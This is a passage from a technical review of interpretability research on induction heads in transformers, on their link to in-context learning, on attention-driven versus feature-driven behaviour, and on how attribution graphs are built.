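With a large β, the head in effect counts only what followed the longest match, while a smaller β also gives weight to shorter matches and to tokens without any match. The paper compares this to Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, a classical method in which a language model mixes word statistics from contexts of several lengths to avoid relying on a few rare examples. The construction shows that an induction circuit can do this, but it doesn't show that trained large models do.

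### Fuzzy induction

A head can also match tokens that are similar rather than identical, which Olsson and colleagues call fuzzy or nearest-neighbour matching. Their claim about in-context learning depends on it, because literal copying is of little use for most tasks. They give examples from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. One head processes a text that appears in English, French and German. At each word, it attends to the word in the earlier version that corresponds in meaning to the next word, even where the word order differs. Another head processes lines such as "April fish", each followed by a number for the type of line. After "January bird", it attends mainly to the label of "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and not to the label of "grey bird". On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colon before the label went to correct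 positions.

Both heads also copy repeated random tokens, so they are induction heads in the behavioural sense. The examples make it plausible that one mechanism does both literal and abstract copying, but they do not show what the heads match on. Olsson and colleagues say they cannot yet prove mechanistically that induction heads do both in general.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed example from Claude Haiku 3.5 in *HeadVis*, which describes an Anthropic tool for inspecting attention heads. In a rhyming text, one head attends strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" has not appeared before, so the head cannot be matching the token. To find out what it matches, Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key. The leading query feature represents an "ea" sound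 at the end of a line, and the leading key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound.

The copying, by contrast, is literal. The leading feature that the OV circuit reads represents a line break, and the leading feature it writes raises the logit of a line break. The head predicts a line break after "gleam" because an earlier line ended after a word with the same vowel. This differs from ordinary induction only in that the head matches the preceding token by its sound instead of its identity. The analysis does not trace how information about the sound of "dream" reached the line break, so it describes only the induction head's part of the circuit.

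Luger and colleagues also found heads that match antonyms, words across languages, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Induction heads in early layers generally copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. The induction score does not measure this looser matching, because it counts only identical tokens. Luger and colleagues compute the score on ordinary text, unlike Olsson and colleagues, but matching "gleam" with "dream" would still add nothing to it.

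### Heads that copy whole words

Even after a fuzzy match, a head may copy only a single token. Translation often requires more, because a word may span several tokens and its translation a different number. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found what they call concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names. They call the ordinary kind token induction heads.

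Feucht and colleagues searched for the two kinds of head by patching. Their prompt contained random tokens followed by a name of several tokens, then the same random tokens and the first token of the name. In a corrupted version, they replaced the whole first half with different tokens, so the model could no longer find the name there. They took one head's output from the run on the intact prompt, at the position just before the name began again, and copied it into the run on the corrupted prompt. If this raised the probability of the name's second token, the head had probably carried information about the whole name. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens in place of the name and measured the effect on the next token only.

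In the four models tested, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two lists of leading heads overlapped little. Single heads could also raise the probability of a second random token, but the largest such effect was at most a third as large as for names. Before a word such as "windowpane", which the tokeniser splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attended to "window". Concept induction heads attended to "ane", the last token, where earlier research had found that models tend to store information about the whole word. Some heads attended to both tokens.

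Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head by replacing its output with its average over other texts. The model had to continue a list of words that repeated or transformed an earlier list. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept induction heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on literal copying. Removing token induction heads ruined the model's copying of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate. The model could still copy ordinary English words when either kind of head was removed, because the other kind is enough for that task. Results for Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b were similar, but the effect of removing token induction heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

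With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated word for word, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a single expression with the same meaning. Both models lost some of the exact wording but kept the content.

Feucht and colleagues also tested what information the concept induction heads carry. They took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish into Italian, and patched them into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The heads therefore carried the word's meaning in a form that later parts of the model could express in another language.

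Heads that specialise in copying whole words can score low on the usual test because its random tokens do not form words.

### The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two different abilities. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains several examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to complete a new one. The researcher measures its accuracy. In the broader sense, in-context learning is the tendency of a model to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues study the broader sense and measure it as

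loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token,

averaged over many texts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A difference of 0.4 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats until the model had seen about 2.5 billion tokens. It rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training, with almost the same value in models of very different sizes. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same period,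 and the overall loss curve had a visible bump, the only place where it did not flatten steadily. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

The changes in the models' predictions were consistent with induction. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

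Olsson and colleagues offer six lines of evidence, the first of which is this simultaneous change. The second is the smeared-key experiment, in which deeper models also developed in-context learning earlier than usual. The third is an ablation experiment, in which removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. The fourth is the translation and pattern-matching heads. The fifth is the theoretical argument that the mechanism known from small models could extend naturally to abstract matching. The sixth is the indirect argument that small and large models resemble each other in so many measurements that the same cause is likely in both.

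They rate the combined strength of this evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence is therefore weakest for the full-scale models, which are of most interest. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on these models, because the compute required grows faster than model size. Except in the experiments that varied the dataset, all the models were also trained on the same tokens in the same order, so the shared timing across 34 models is weaker evidence than it would be if their training had been independent. The timing evidence also applies mainly to the period of the abrupt change.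 Other mechanisms could take over later in training while the loss difference stays at 0.4 nats.

A higher loss difference can mean that a model has become worse at predicting the start of a text. When Olsson and colleagues removed heads that were not induction heads, in-context learning by this measure usually appeared to increase. They suggest that the damage made ordinary prediction worse, which left more tokens whose prediction in-context learning could improve. The effects of removing several heads also do not simply add up. For example, an MLP layer may still work if either of two heads is removed but fail if both are.

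### Tracing the heads to training examples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested the connection during training by changing the data. They first estimated which examples help an induction head to form, with a technique called influence functions. It estimates how a quantity f would change if training gave slightly more weight to an example z:

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f.

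Here L(z) is the loss on the example, ∇ is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Usually f is the model's loss on a test example, but Chen and colleagues replaced it with a measure of the head's behaviour and restricted the calculation to the head's own parameters. An example z has a positive influence if training on it moves these parameters in a direction that strengthens induction. Since H is too large to invert exactly, they used an approximation.

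They then retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the period when induction heads normally appear. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly, and duplicating those examples made them form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random examples had no such effect.

Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, including XML and LaTeX code, database entries, and a meaningless string of a few characters repeated many times. Copying helps a model predict such text, so the result fits the function of the heads. The examples were spread evenly over the training data, although the heads appear abruptly. Induction scores still rose when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the examples during part of the period, and in the main experiments the scores eventually reached similar levels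 with and without the changes. The influential examples therefore affect when induction heads form more than whether they form.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model extract patterns from the influential examples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score of the 14-million-parameter model from 0.432 to 0.485 by the end of the test period. The same text raised the score of the 160-million-parameter model from 0.508 to 0.558. Text based on the larger model's own influential examples raised its score only to 0.521.

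When the changes to the data strengthened or weakened induction heads, in-context learning changed in the same direction. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence for the claim of Olsson and colleagues. It goes beyond the original observation that the two changed at the same time, because the experiment intervened on the data. But repetitive text trains the whole model, not only its induction heads, so it could also improve in-context learning by other routes. Chen and colleagues accept that hidden confounders are possible. They measured in-context learning by a difference in loss, so their experiment does not address few-shot accuracy. They identified influential examples for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain those models.

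### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova ran some of the ablations that Olsson and colleagues lacked, using Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy. In one task, the model sees four-letter sequences labeled "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, the label depends on whether a pair of words names a fruit and an animal or a piece of furniture and a profession. The labels have no meaning of their own, so the model can learn the rule only from the examples.

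The researchers took the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with their averages over other texts. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. They also tried a narrower intervention, attention knockout, in which the heads keep working but cannot attend to tokens that followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy changed as follows.

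| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% of heads removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed | Pattern blocked in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| InternLM, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 84.1% | 61.2% |
| InternLM, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 96.3% | 83.3% |

Guessing gives about 50% accuracy. One per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B is about 10 of 1,024, so these heads have a large effect for their number. The knockout results suggest that most of this effect comes from where the heads attend. In InternLM, blocking the attention pattern reduced performance even more than removing the heads.

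Literal induction is not enough to solve these tasks. The prompt ends in a colon, and each earlier colon was followed by "Foo" or "Bar", so a head that only matched the colon would attend equally to all the labels. Either the heads must match something about the whole example, or other parts of the model must select the label. Crosbie and Shutova show one induction head that attended from the last colon mainly to the correct label, but they found such patterns only in some cases.

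Researchers measured how much ten examples in the prompt improve accuracy on ordinary language tasks, compared with no examples. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing induction heads amounting to 1% of all heads in Llama-3-8B reduced this benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. When the task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews, removing the induction heads eliminated the benefit. On a hate-speech task, however, removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B did not reduce the benefit more than removing random heads.

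*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on serial recall, where a model has to reproduce a list in order. Removing heads with high induction scores harmed performance more than removing random heads. It also weakened the models' tendency to follow a repeated item with the item that had come after it before. Induction heads should matter most in this task because it is close to literal copying.

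An ablation can show that a component contributes without showing that it is the main cause. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the strongest induction head from small models and measured the effect on a synthetic copying task. In Pythia-70M, this changed the in-context learning score by 1.41, while removing the MLP layer at the same depth changed it by 2.16. Across eight models, those with higher induction scores tended to gain more from context, but the correlation (0.57) was not statistically significant. Crosbie and Shutova likewise note that their experiments cannot rule out other mechanisms.

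### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt argue that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot learning than induction heads. These are the heads whose outputs make up a function vector, which represents a task such as "give the opposite". Researchers compute the vector by averaging each of these heads' outputs over many prompts for the task and adding up the averages. If they add the vector to the residual stream on a prompt whose examples give no useful information, the model often carries out the task anyway.

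Yin and Steinhardt find function-vector heads by first shuffling the answers in a few-shot prompt. In an antonym task, for example, "hot" might appear with the opposite of another word. They then replace one head's output with its average over correct prompts for the task, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. This increase, averaged over tasks, is the head's function-vector score.

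They compared the top 2% of heads on the function-vector score with the top 2% on the induction score, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still related: in most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore remove part of the function-vector mechanism by accident.

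Yin and Steinhardt first removed heads without allowing for this connection. Accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks fell more when they removed function-vector heads, but removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random heads, in agreement with Crosbie and Shutova. They then repeated the test, leaving the strongest heads of the other kind in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy sharply.

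On the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used, removing induction heads instead had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the two meanings of in-context learning. Induction heads help a model predict later tokens in ordinary text, where names and phrases recur, while few-shot accuracy depends more on heads that represent the task.

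The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their causal effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads for their attention on random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduced this problem, but heads chosen for their effect on some few-shot tasks are still more likely to affect others. The exclusion also leaves out heads that do both. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the apparent effect of induction heads to these shared heads, and the experiment cannot show whether they help through induction, function vectors or both.

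The attention knockout by Crosbie and Shutova also does not distinguish literal prefix matching from working out the task. It prevented heads from attending to the labels in the examples, and a head that works out the task would probably need those labels too. The studies also used different models and different kinds of tasks. They agree that some heads with high induction scores matter for few-shot learning, but the stronger claim that literal prefix matching drives it in large models does not hold up in the controlled ablations.

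Induction may still help function-vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector scores began to rise at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept improving afterwards. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

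Yin and Steinhardt propose that induction is a simple early solution that some heads later replace with a better one. This does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads may combine induction with other functions, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. Function-vector heads with low induction scores should then matter less, but in the ablations they mattered a great deal. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

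Other results also point to a mixture of mechanisms. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B learns the structure of a graph from its context. Neither copying by induction nor statistical inference about the structure was enough to describe the model's behaviour.

Feucht and colleagues could separate the contributions of function-vector heads and concept induction heads in translation. When they transferred the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian. Transferring the outputs of concept induction heads between prompts changed the word but kept the output language. In both Llama models, however, the strongest concept induction head was also the strongest function-vector head.

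## Attention-driven and feature-driven behaviour

An induction head can change a model's prediction by attending to a different position, or by attending to the same position and copying a different token from it. Ameisen and colleagues use a similar contrast to explain which prompts suit their attribution graphs. They chose case studies in which the attention patterns are not the "crux" of the computation. The field has no standard names for the two sides of this contrast, so "attention-driven" and "feature-driven" are working labels.

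### Splitting the difference between two prompts

The labels become precise when they describe a comparison. Take two prompts of the same length and one head at the last position. In the first prompt, the head gives position k the weight A_k, and v_k = W_OV x_k is the vector it would add if it attended to k alone. In the second prompt, these become A_k + ΔA_k and v_k + Δv_k. The head's output therefore changes by

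Σ_k ΔA_k v_k + Σ_k A_k Δv_k + Σ_k ΔA_k Δv_k.

The pattern term, Σ ΔA v, is the effect of changing the weights while keeping the old content. The content term, Σ A Δv, is the effect of changing the content while keeping the old weights. The joint term, Σ ΔA Δv, covers positions where both changed. The difference is attention-driven if the pattern term accounts for most of it, and feature-driven if the content term does and the weights hardly change. When the joint term is large, the sizes of the other two depend on which prompt is treated as the first. Adding half of the joint term to each of them removes this dependence.

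The four-token text "Aunt Sally smiled Aunt" can illustrate the split with invented numbers. If "Mary" replaces "Sally", position 2 still follows "Aunt" and its attention weight stays at 0.999, so the pattern and joint terms are zero. The content term lowers the logit of "Sally" by 4.995 and raises the logit of "Mary" by the same amount, so the difference is feature-driven.

If "Uncle" replaces the first "Aunt" instead, no position follows an earlier "Aunt", so all four scores are 0 and every weight is 1/4. The logits change as follows.

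| Logit | Pattern term | Content term | Joint term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | −3.745 | 0 | 0 | −3.745 |
| smiled | +1.248 | 0 | 0 | +1.248 |
| Aunt | +2.497 | −0.002 | −1.248 | +1.247 |
| Uncle | 0 | +0.002 | +1.248 | +1.250 |

The drop for "Sally" comes entirely from the pattern, so it is attention-driven. The joint term matters only for "Aunt" and "Uncle", because position 1 both holds a new word and gains weight. With a start token of score 4 and value zero, the logit of "Sally" would fall from 4.91 to 0.09, again entirely through the pattern term.

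The same prediction on the same prompt can be attention-driven or feature-driven, depending on which other prompt it is compared with. In "Aunt Sally Uncle Tom Aunt", changing the last word to "Uncle" changes the prediction from "Sally" to "Tom". The first four tokens are the same in both versions and only the head's attention to them differs, so the prediction is attention-driven in this comparison.

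The same change to a prompt can cause a feature-driven difference in one head and an attention-driven difference in another. When "Uncle" replaces the first "Aunt", the previous-token head still attends one position back, and only the word it records changes. This feature-driven difference causes the attention-driven difference in the induction head.

In a real model, researchers can estimate the terms by patching only the attention weights or only the value vectors from one run into the other. To test the whole model, they can run the second prompt with every attention pattern taken from the first. If the model still gives the second prompt's answer, the change of content was enough to produce that answer.

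### Features that select and features that add

One objection to this distinction is that a head computes its attention scores from the residual stream, so if features describe the stream, they also determine where the head attends. Every attention-driven difference would then be a feature-driven difference at an earlier step.

The premise is right, but a feature can affect a head's output in two ways. It can add something to the output through the value vectors. It can also select, through the queries or keys, by changing how much weight each position's content gets.

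In the four-token text, the head uses the record of "Aunt" at position 2 to select that position, then adds the contribution of the token there, "Sally", to the output. Erasing the record changes the output only if the head recomputes its attention weights. Erasing "Sally" from that position removes its whole logit of 4.995 whether or not the head recomputes them.

One feature can both attract a head's attention and determine what the head copies. The word "Ralph" does both in the one-layer heads that attend from "R" to "Ralph" and predict "alph". A feature's role can also change between layers. The previous-token head adds the record of "Aunt", and the induction head then uses that record to select where to attend. The contrast is therefore between two uses of a feature at a given head, and a list of the features in a prompt is not enough to tell which use matters. Ameisen and colleagues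 make a similar distinction when they write that their graphs account for the information that moves between positions, but not for why the model moved it. The same distinction applies to multiple-choice questions, where the difficulty is in explaining how the model finds the right letter to copy.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a case of mostly feature-driven behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features that promote naming a capital, activate features that raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas features.

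To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for the word "capital", the features for naming a capital weakened and the Texas features were largely unchanged.

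The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the corresponding features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps sometimes required a stronger intervention when the new features did not represent a US state.

The swap changes content. Ameisen and colleagues, who developed the intervention technique, hold the attention patterns at their original values when they apply it, so new content under the old patterns was enough to change the answer. This does not show that the patterns are the same on the Dallas and Oakland prompts, because the intervention did not let them vary.

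In a second example from Ameisen and colleagues, the same model completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". The model brings information about both numbers to the equals sign, where features combine it along parallel paths. One path computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, so the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

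These examples do not show how common feature-driven differences are. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present success cases. Prompts where the behaviour depends mainly on attention were unlikely to be among those cases.

### When the prompt contradicts a fact

A prompt can also put copying in conflict with recalled knowledge. Given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a model can copy "Google" from the first sentence or recall "Apple" from training. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set-up to trace how one mechanism comes to dominate the prediction. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments and extended them to a newer model.

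They first had to fix the data. The original study was meant to use only prompts whose facts the model knew, but GPT-2 small gave the correct fact as its top prediction on just 5,179 of the study's 10,000 prompts. After they applied a new filter, 6,098 prompts remained for GPT-2 small, and it copied the false answer on 95% of them.

The researchers intervened only on attention, multiplying the weight from the last token to the false answer ("Google") by five in one head in each of the last two layers. They also tried a version of the task that ends with "What company developed iPhone? Answer:" instead of the repeated sentence. GPT-2 small gave the following numbers of answers.

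| Prompt | Attention to the false answer | Factual | Copied | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Unchanged | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Five times as large | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Five times as large | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The two heads lower the logit of the word they attend to, so more attention to "Google" suppresses the copied answer and makes "Apple" more likely. This is visible in the question format, where copied answers fell by 1,996 but factual answers rose by only 593. In the other 1,403 cases, the model output something else. If the heads had strengthened recall, most of the lost copies should have become correct answers.

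In the decomposition, the intervention supplies a ΔA at one position and leaves the content there unchanged. It shows that attention to this position can decide the outcome, but not that a difference in attention is why the model ordinarily gives the fact on 5% of the prompts and the copy on the rest. The multiplication also comes after softmax, so the weights no longer sum to one and the change may be larger than any the model would produce itself.

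Rewording the prompt as a question, a more natural contrast, raised the share of factual answers from 5% to about 50%, although the two sets of prompts are not identical. Dotsinski and colleagues attribute the increase to the loss of the repeated sentence, which had made copying easy. This suggests that the difference is attention-driven, since literal induction needs a repeated sequence to match. But the new wording also changes the features on every token of the question, and we cannot separate the influence of attention from that of features by counting answers.

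The first word of the prompt also affected the results. GPT-2 small gave the fact on 1.9% of the prompts when the first word was "Review" instead of "Redefine", and on 6.4% when it was "Assess". Under the same attention intervention, the share of factual answers ranged from 31% to 50% depending on the first word.

Subject matter had an even larger influence. Over half of the original prompts were about cars and computers, and many of the product names contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". A model can answer such a prompt correctly by copying from the name, so the competition may be between two copied answers rather than between copying and recall. With the intervention, factual answers outnumbered copies only for cars, computers, and internet and telecoms.

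The heads were also harder to find in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers disabled the one head that strongly favoured the copy, and separately multiplied the attention of the two heads that most favoured the fact by five. Both changes had only a mild effect, and the factual share rose from 15% to 22%. Llama may use more heads to choose between the fact and the copy, or the search may have missed the important ones because it applied the unembedding to vectors from intermediate layers, which can be unreliable in larger models.

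### Why the attention weights do not settle the question

In GPT-2 small, the heads that favour "Google" and those that favour "Apple" all attend strongly to "Google", so a picture of their attention patterns would not show that they have opposite effects. Researchers disputed how much such pictures explain even earlier, when most language models had a different design.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied mainly recurrent networks with a single attention layer before the output. Recurrent networks process a text word by word. The paper argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. Neither condition held consistently. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average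 τ between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the model's own weights emphasised "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" gave practically the same prediction.

The pattern term helps explain how this can happen. Attention weights add up to one, so the changes ΔA add up to zero. If the vectors v_k are nearly equal, Σ ΔA v is nearly zero however much the weights change. A recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's vector, which can make the vectors similar. Jain and Wallace found much closer agreement, with a τ of about 0.65 for film reviews, in a simpler network that encodes each word separately. In an induction head, the vectors are very different because each position has a different token to copy.

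In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the finding about weak agreement but disputed the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with trained parameters, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text without showing that any model would produce the replacements. Finding alternative weights also shows only that the original weights are not the sole possible explanation.

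Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word equal weight. On news topics, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so this task cannot show whether attention explains anything. On a task about diabetes in medical records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the attention differed less from the original than the replacements Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the weights carried useful information, they fixed them in a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this classifier scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. But on a task about anaemia, the alternative weights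 did as well as the original ones.

Jain and Wallace computed their gradients with the attention weights held fixed, so the gradients, like frozen attention, miss any word that matters because it changes where the model attends. This limitation does not explain the weak agreement, since deleting words one at a time, which lets the weights change, gave similar results.

The numbers from 2019 do not apply to transformers with dozens of attention layers, but the objection about replaced weights still does. Multiplying an attention weight by five also produces a weight that the model did not compute. Patterns copied from a run on another prompt at least come from the model's own QK circuits, but combining them with the original prompt's content still creates a state that the model may never reach by itself.

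Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how researchers moved from displaying attention patterns to removing heads. They cite work by Michel and colleagues in which the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Removing a head removes both its pattern and its content, so even a large effect does not show which of the two mattered.

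A model can also behave differently when its attention patterns are similar. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. When the pressure to use the word was high, the share of attention on its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These figures suggest that the difference in behaviour is not attention-driven, but they are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a change in a few important heads.

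### Comparing a head with its own average

The decomposition needs a second prompt, and the choice of that prompt affects the result. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) instead compare each head with its own average behaviour. For every pair of common tokens, they average how much the head attends from one to the other when both are present, using about two million tokens of text. They also average the vector the head moves from each token. For a new text, they rescale the average weights to add up to one over the tokens present, and use them to predict the head's output.

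The prediction depends on which tokens are in the text but not on their order. It is therefore the same for "Aunt Sally smiled Aunt" and "Sally Aunt smiled Aunt", although an induction head should copy "Sally" in the first text and "smiled" in the second.

With Â for the predicted weights and μ for the average vectors, the error of the prediction is

Σ (A − Â) v + Σ Â (v − μ),

where each sum runs over the tokens in the text. The attention term, Σ (A − Â) v, is zero if the head attends as its average predicts. The value term, Σ Â (v − μ), is zero if every token supplies its average vector. This is the earlier decomposition with the average as the first prompt, except that the joint term now counts as attention.

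Adler and colleagues measure the error as one minus the cosine similarity between the actual and predicted outputs. They average this number over all heads and divide it between the two terms. They apply the measure to four kinds of prompt, including induction prompts, which repeat part of a random sequence, and random prompts, which use the same sequences and final tokens but stop before the repetition.

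| Model and prompts | Attention term | Value term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, induction | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 small, few-shot | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 small, ordinary text | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 small, random | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, induction | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, few-shot | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary text | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
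| Gemma-2-2B, random | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

A large attention term is not enough to show that a model is using its context, since the term is larger for random tokens than for ordinary text. This is because averages from ordinary text predict attention poorly on random sequences. Comparing induction prompts with matched random prompts is more informative. In GPT-2 small, repetition adds 0.15 to the attention term and only 0.02 to the value term, which supports calling this difference attention-driven. In Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, repetition increases the two terms about equally, adding 0.06 to the attention term and 0.07 to the value term, although the attention term remains much larger. These figures are averages over all heads, including many that are not induction heads.

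Adler and colleagues also ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how far their average output for each token departs from the prediction. Three heads with induction scores of at least 0.90 came 9th, 15th and 17th. They explain that such a head attends to a token because of what came before it, which can't be determined from the token's identity. They describe these heads as highly dominated by the attention term, but that term makes up only about 60% of their deviation. It makes up 30% to 46% for the five heads in the top twenty that copy names in sentences like the one about Mary and John.

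The ranking alone does not identify induction heads, since five of the top seven heads move information about positions and have induction scores near zero. Evidence from training strengthens the link to induction. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the correlation between a head's deviation and its induction score was not significantly different from zero up to step 256. It reached 0.71 when induction heads formed, then declined somewhat as other heads also began to depend on context.

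Previous-token heads rank near the bottom, even though induction heads depend on them. This agrees with the "Aunt" and "Uncle" comparison, in which the induction head's pattern changes but the previous-token head's does not. Adler and colleagues propose that in-context retrieval generally relies on early heads that apply the same rule at every position and later heads that use the results selectively.

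However, a low rank means only that a head is predictable on average. The method predicts a previous-token head badly on any single text, because the head puts almost all its weight on one position while the predicted weights are spread over the tokens present. Adler and colleagues average the head's output over many texts before the comparison, which cancels these errors. A head that attends purely by position can therefore look as if token identities determined where it attends.

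## Why attribution graphs leave out the reason a model attends where it does

An attribution graph for the "Aunt Sally" text shows that the model copied "Sally" from an earlier position. As Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show why the model attended to that position. This limitation comes from how they build the graphs, so a larger or better-trained transcoder would not remove it.

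### Building the graph

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features replace the MLP layers. Each feature has an encoder vector and one or more decoder vectors. The feature's preactivation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. If the preactivation is above a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation. Otherwise the activation is zero. An active feature multiplies its decoder vectors by its activation and adds the results to the outputs of its own MLP layer and later ones.

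The features reproduce the MLP outputs only approximately, and the errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record every attention pattern, each layer normalisation's denominator, and the transcoder's error at each layer and position. They then add the errors back in and hold all the recorded values constant. On that prompt, the local replacement model produces exactly the same logits as the original, and its only nonlinear steps are the feature thresholds.

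The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the output logits. An edge gives the amount that a source node s adds to the preactivation of a target feature t, or to a logit. If the only route from s to t runs through one attention head, the edge is

a_s × A(q,k) × g_tᵀ W_OV d_s,

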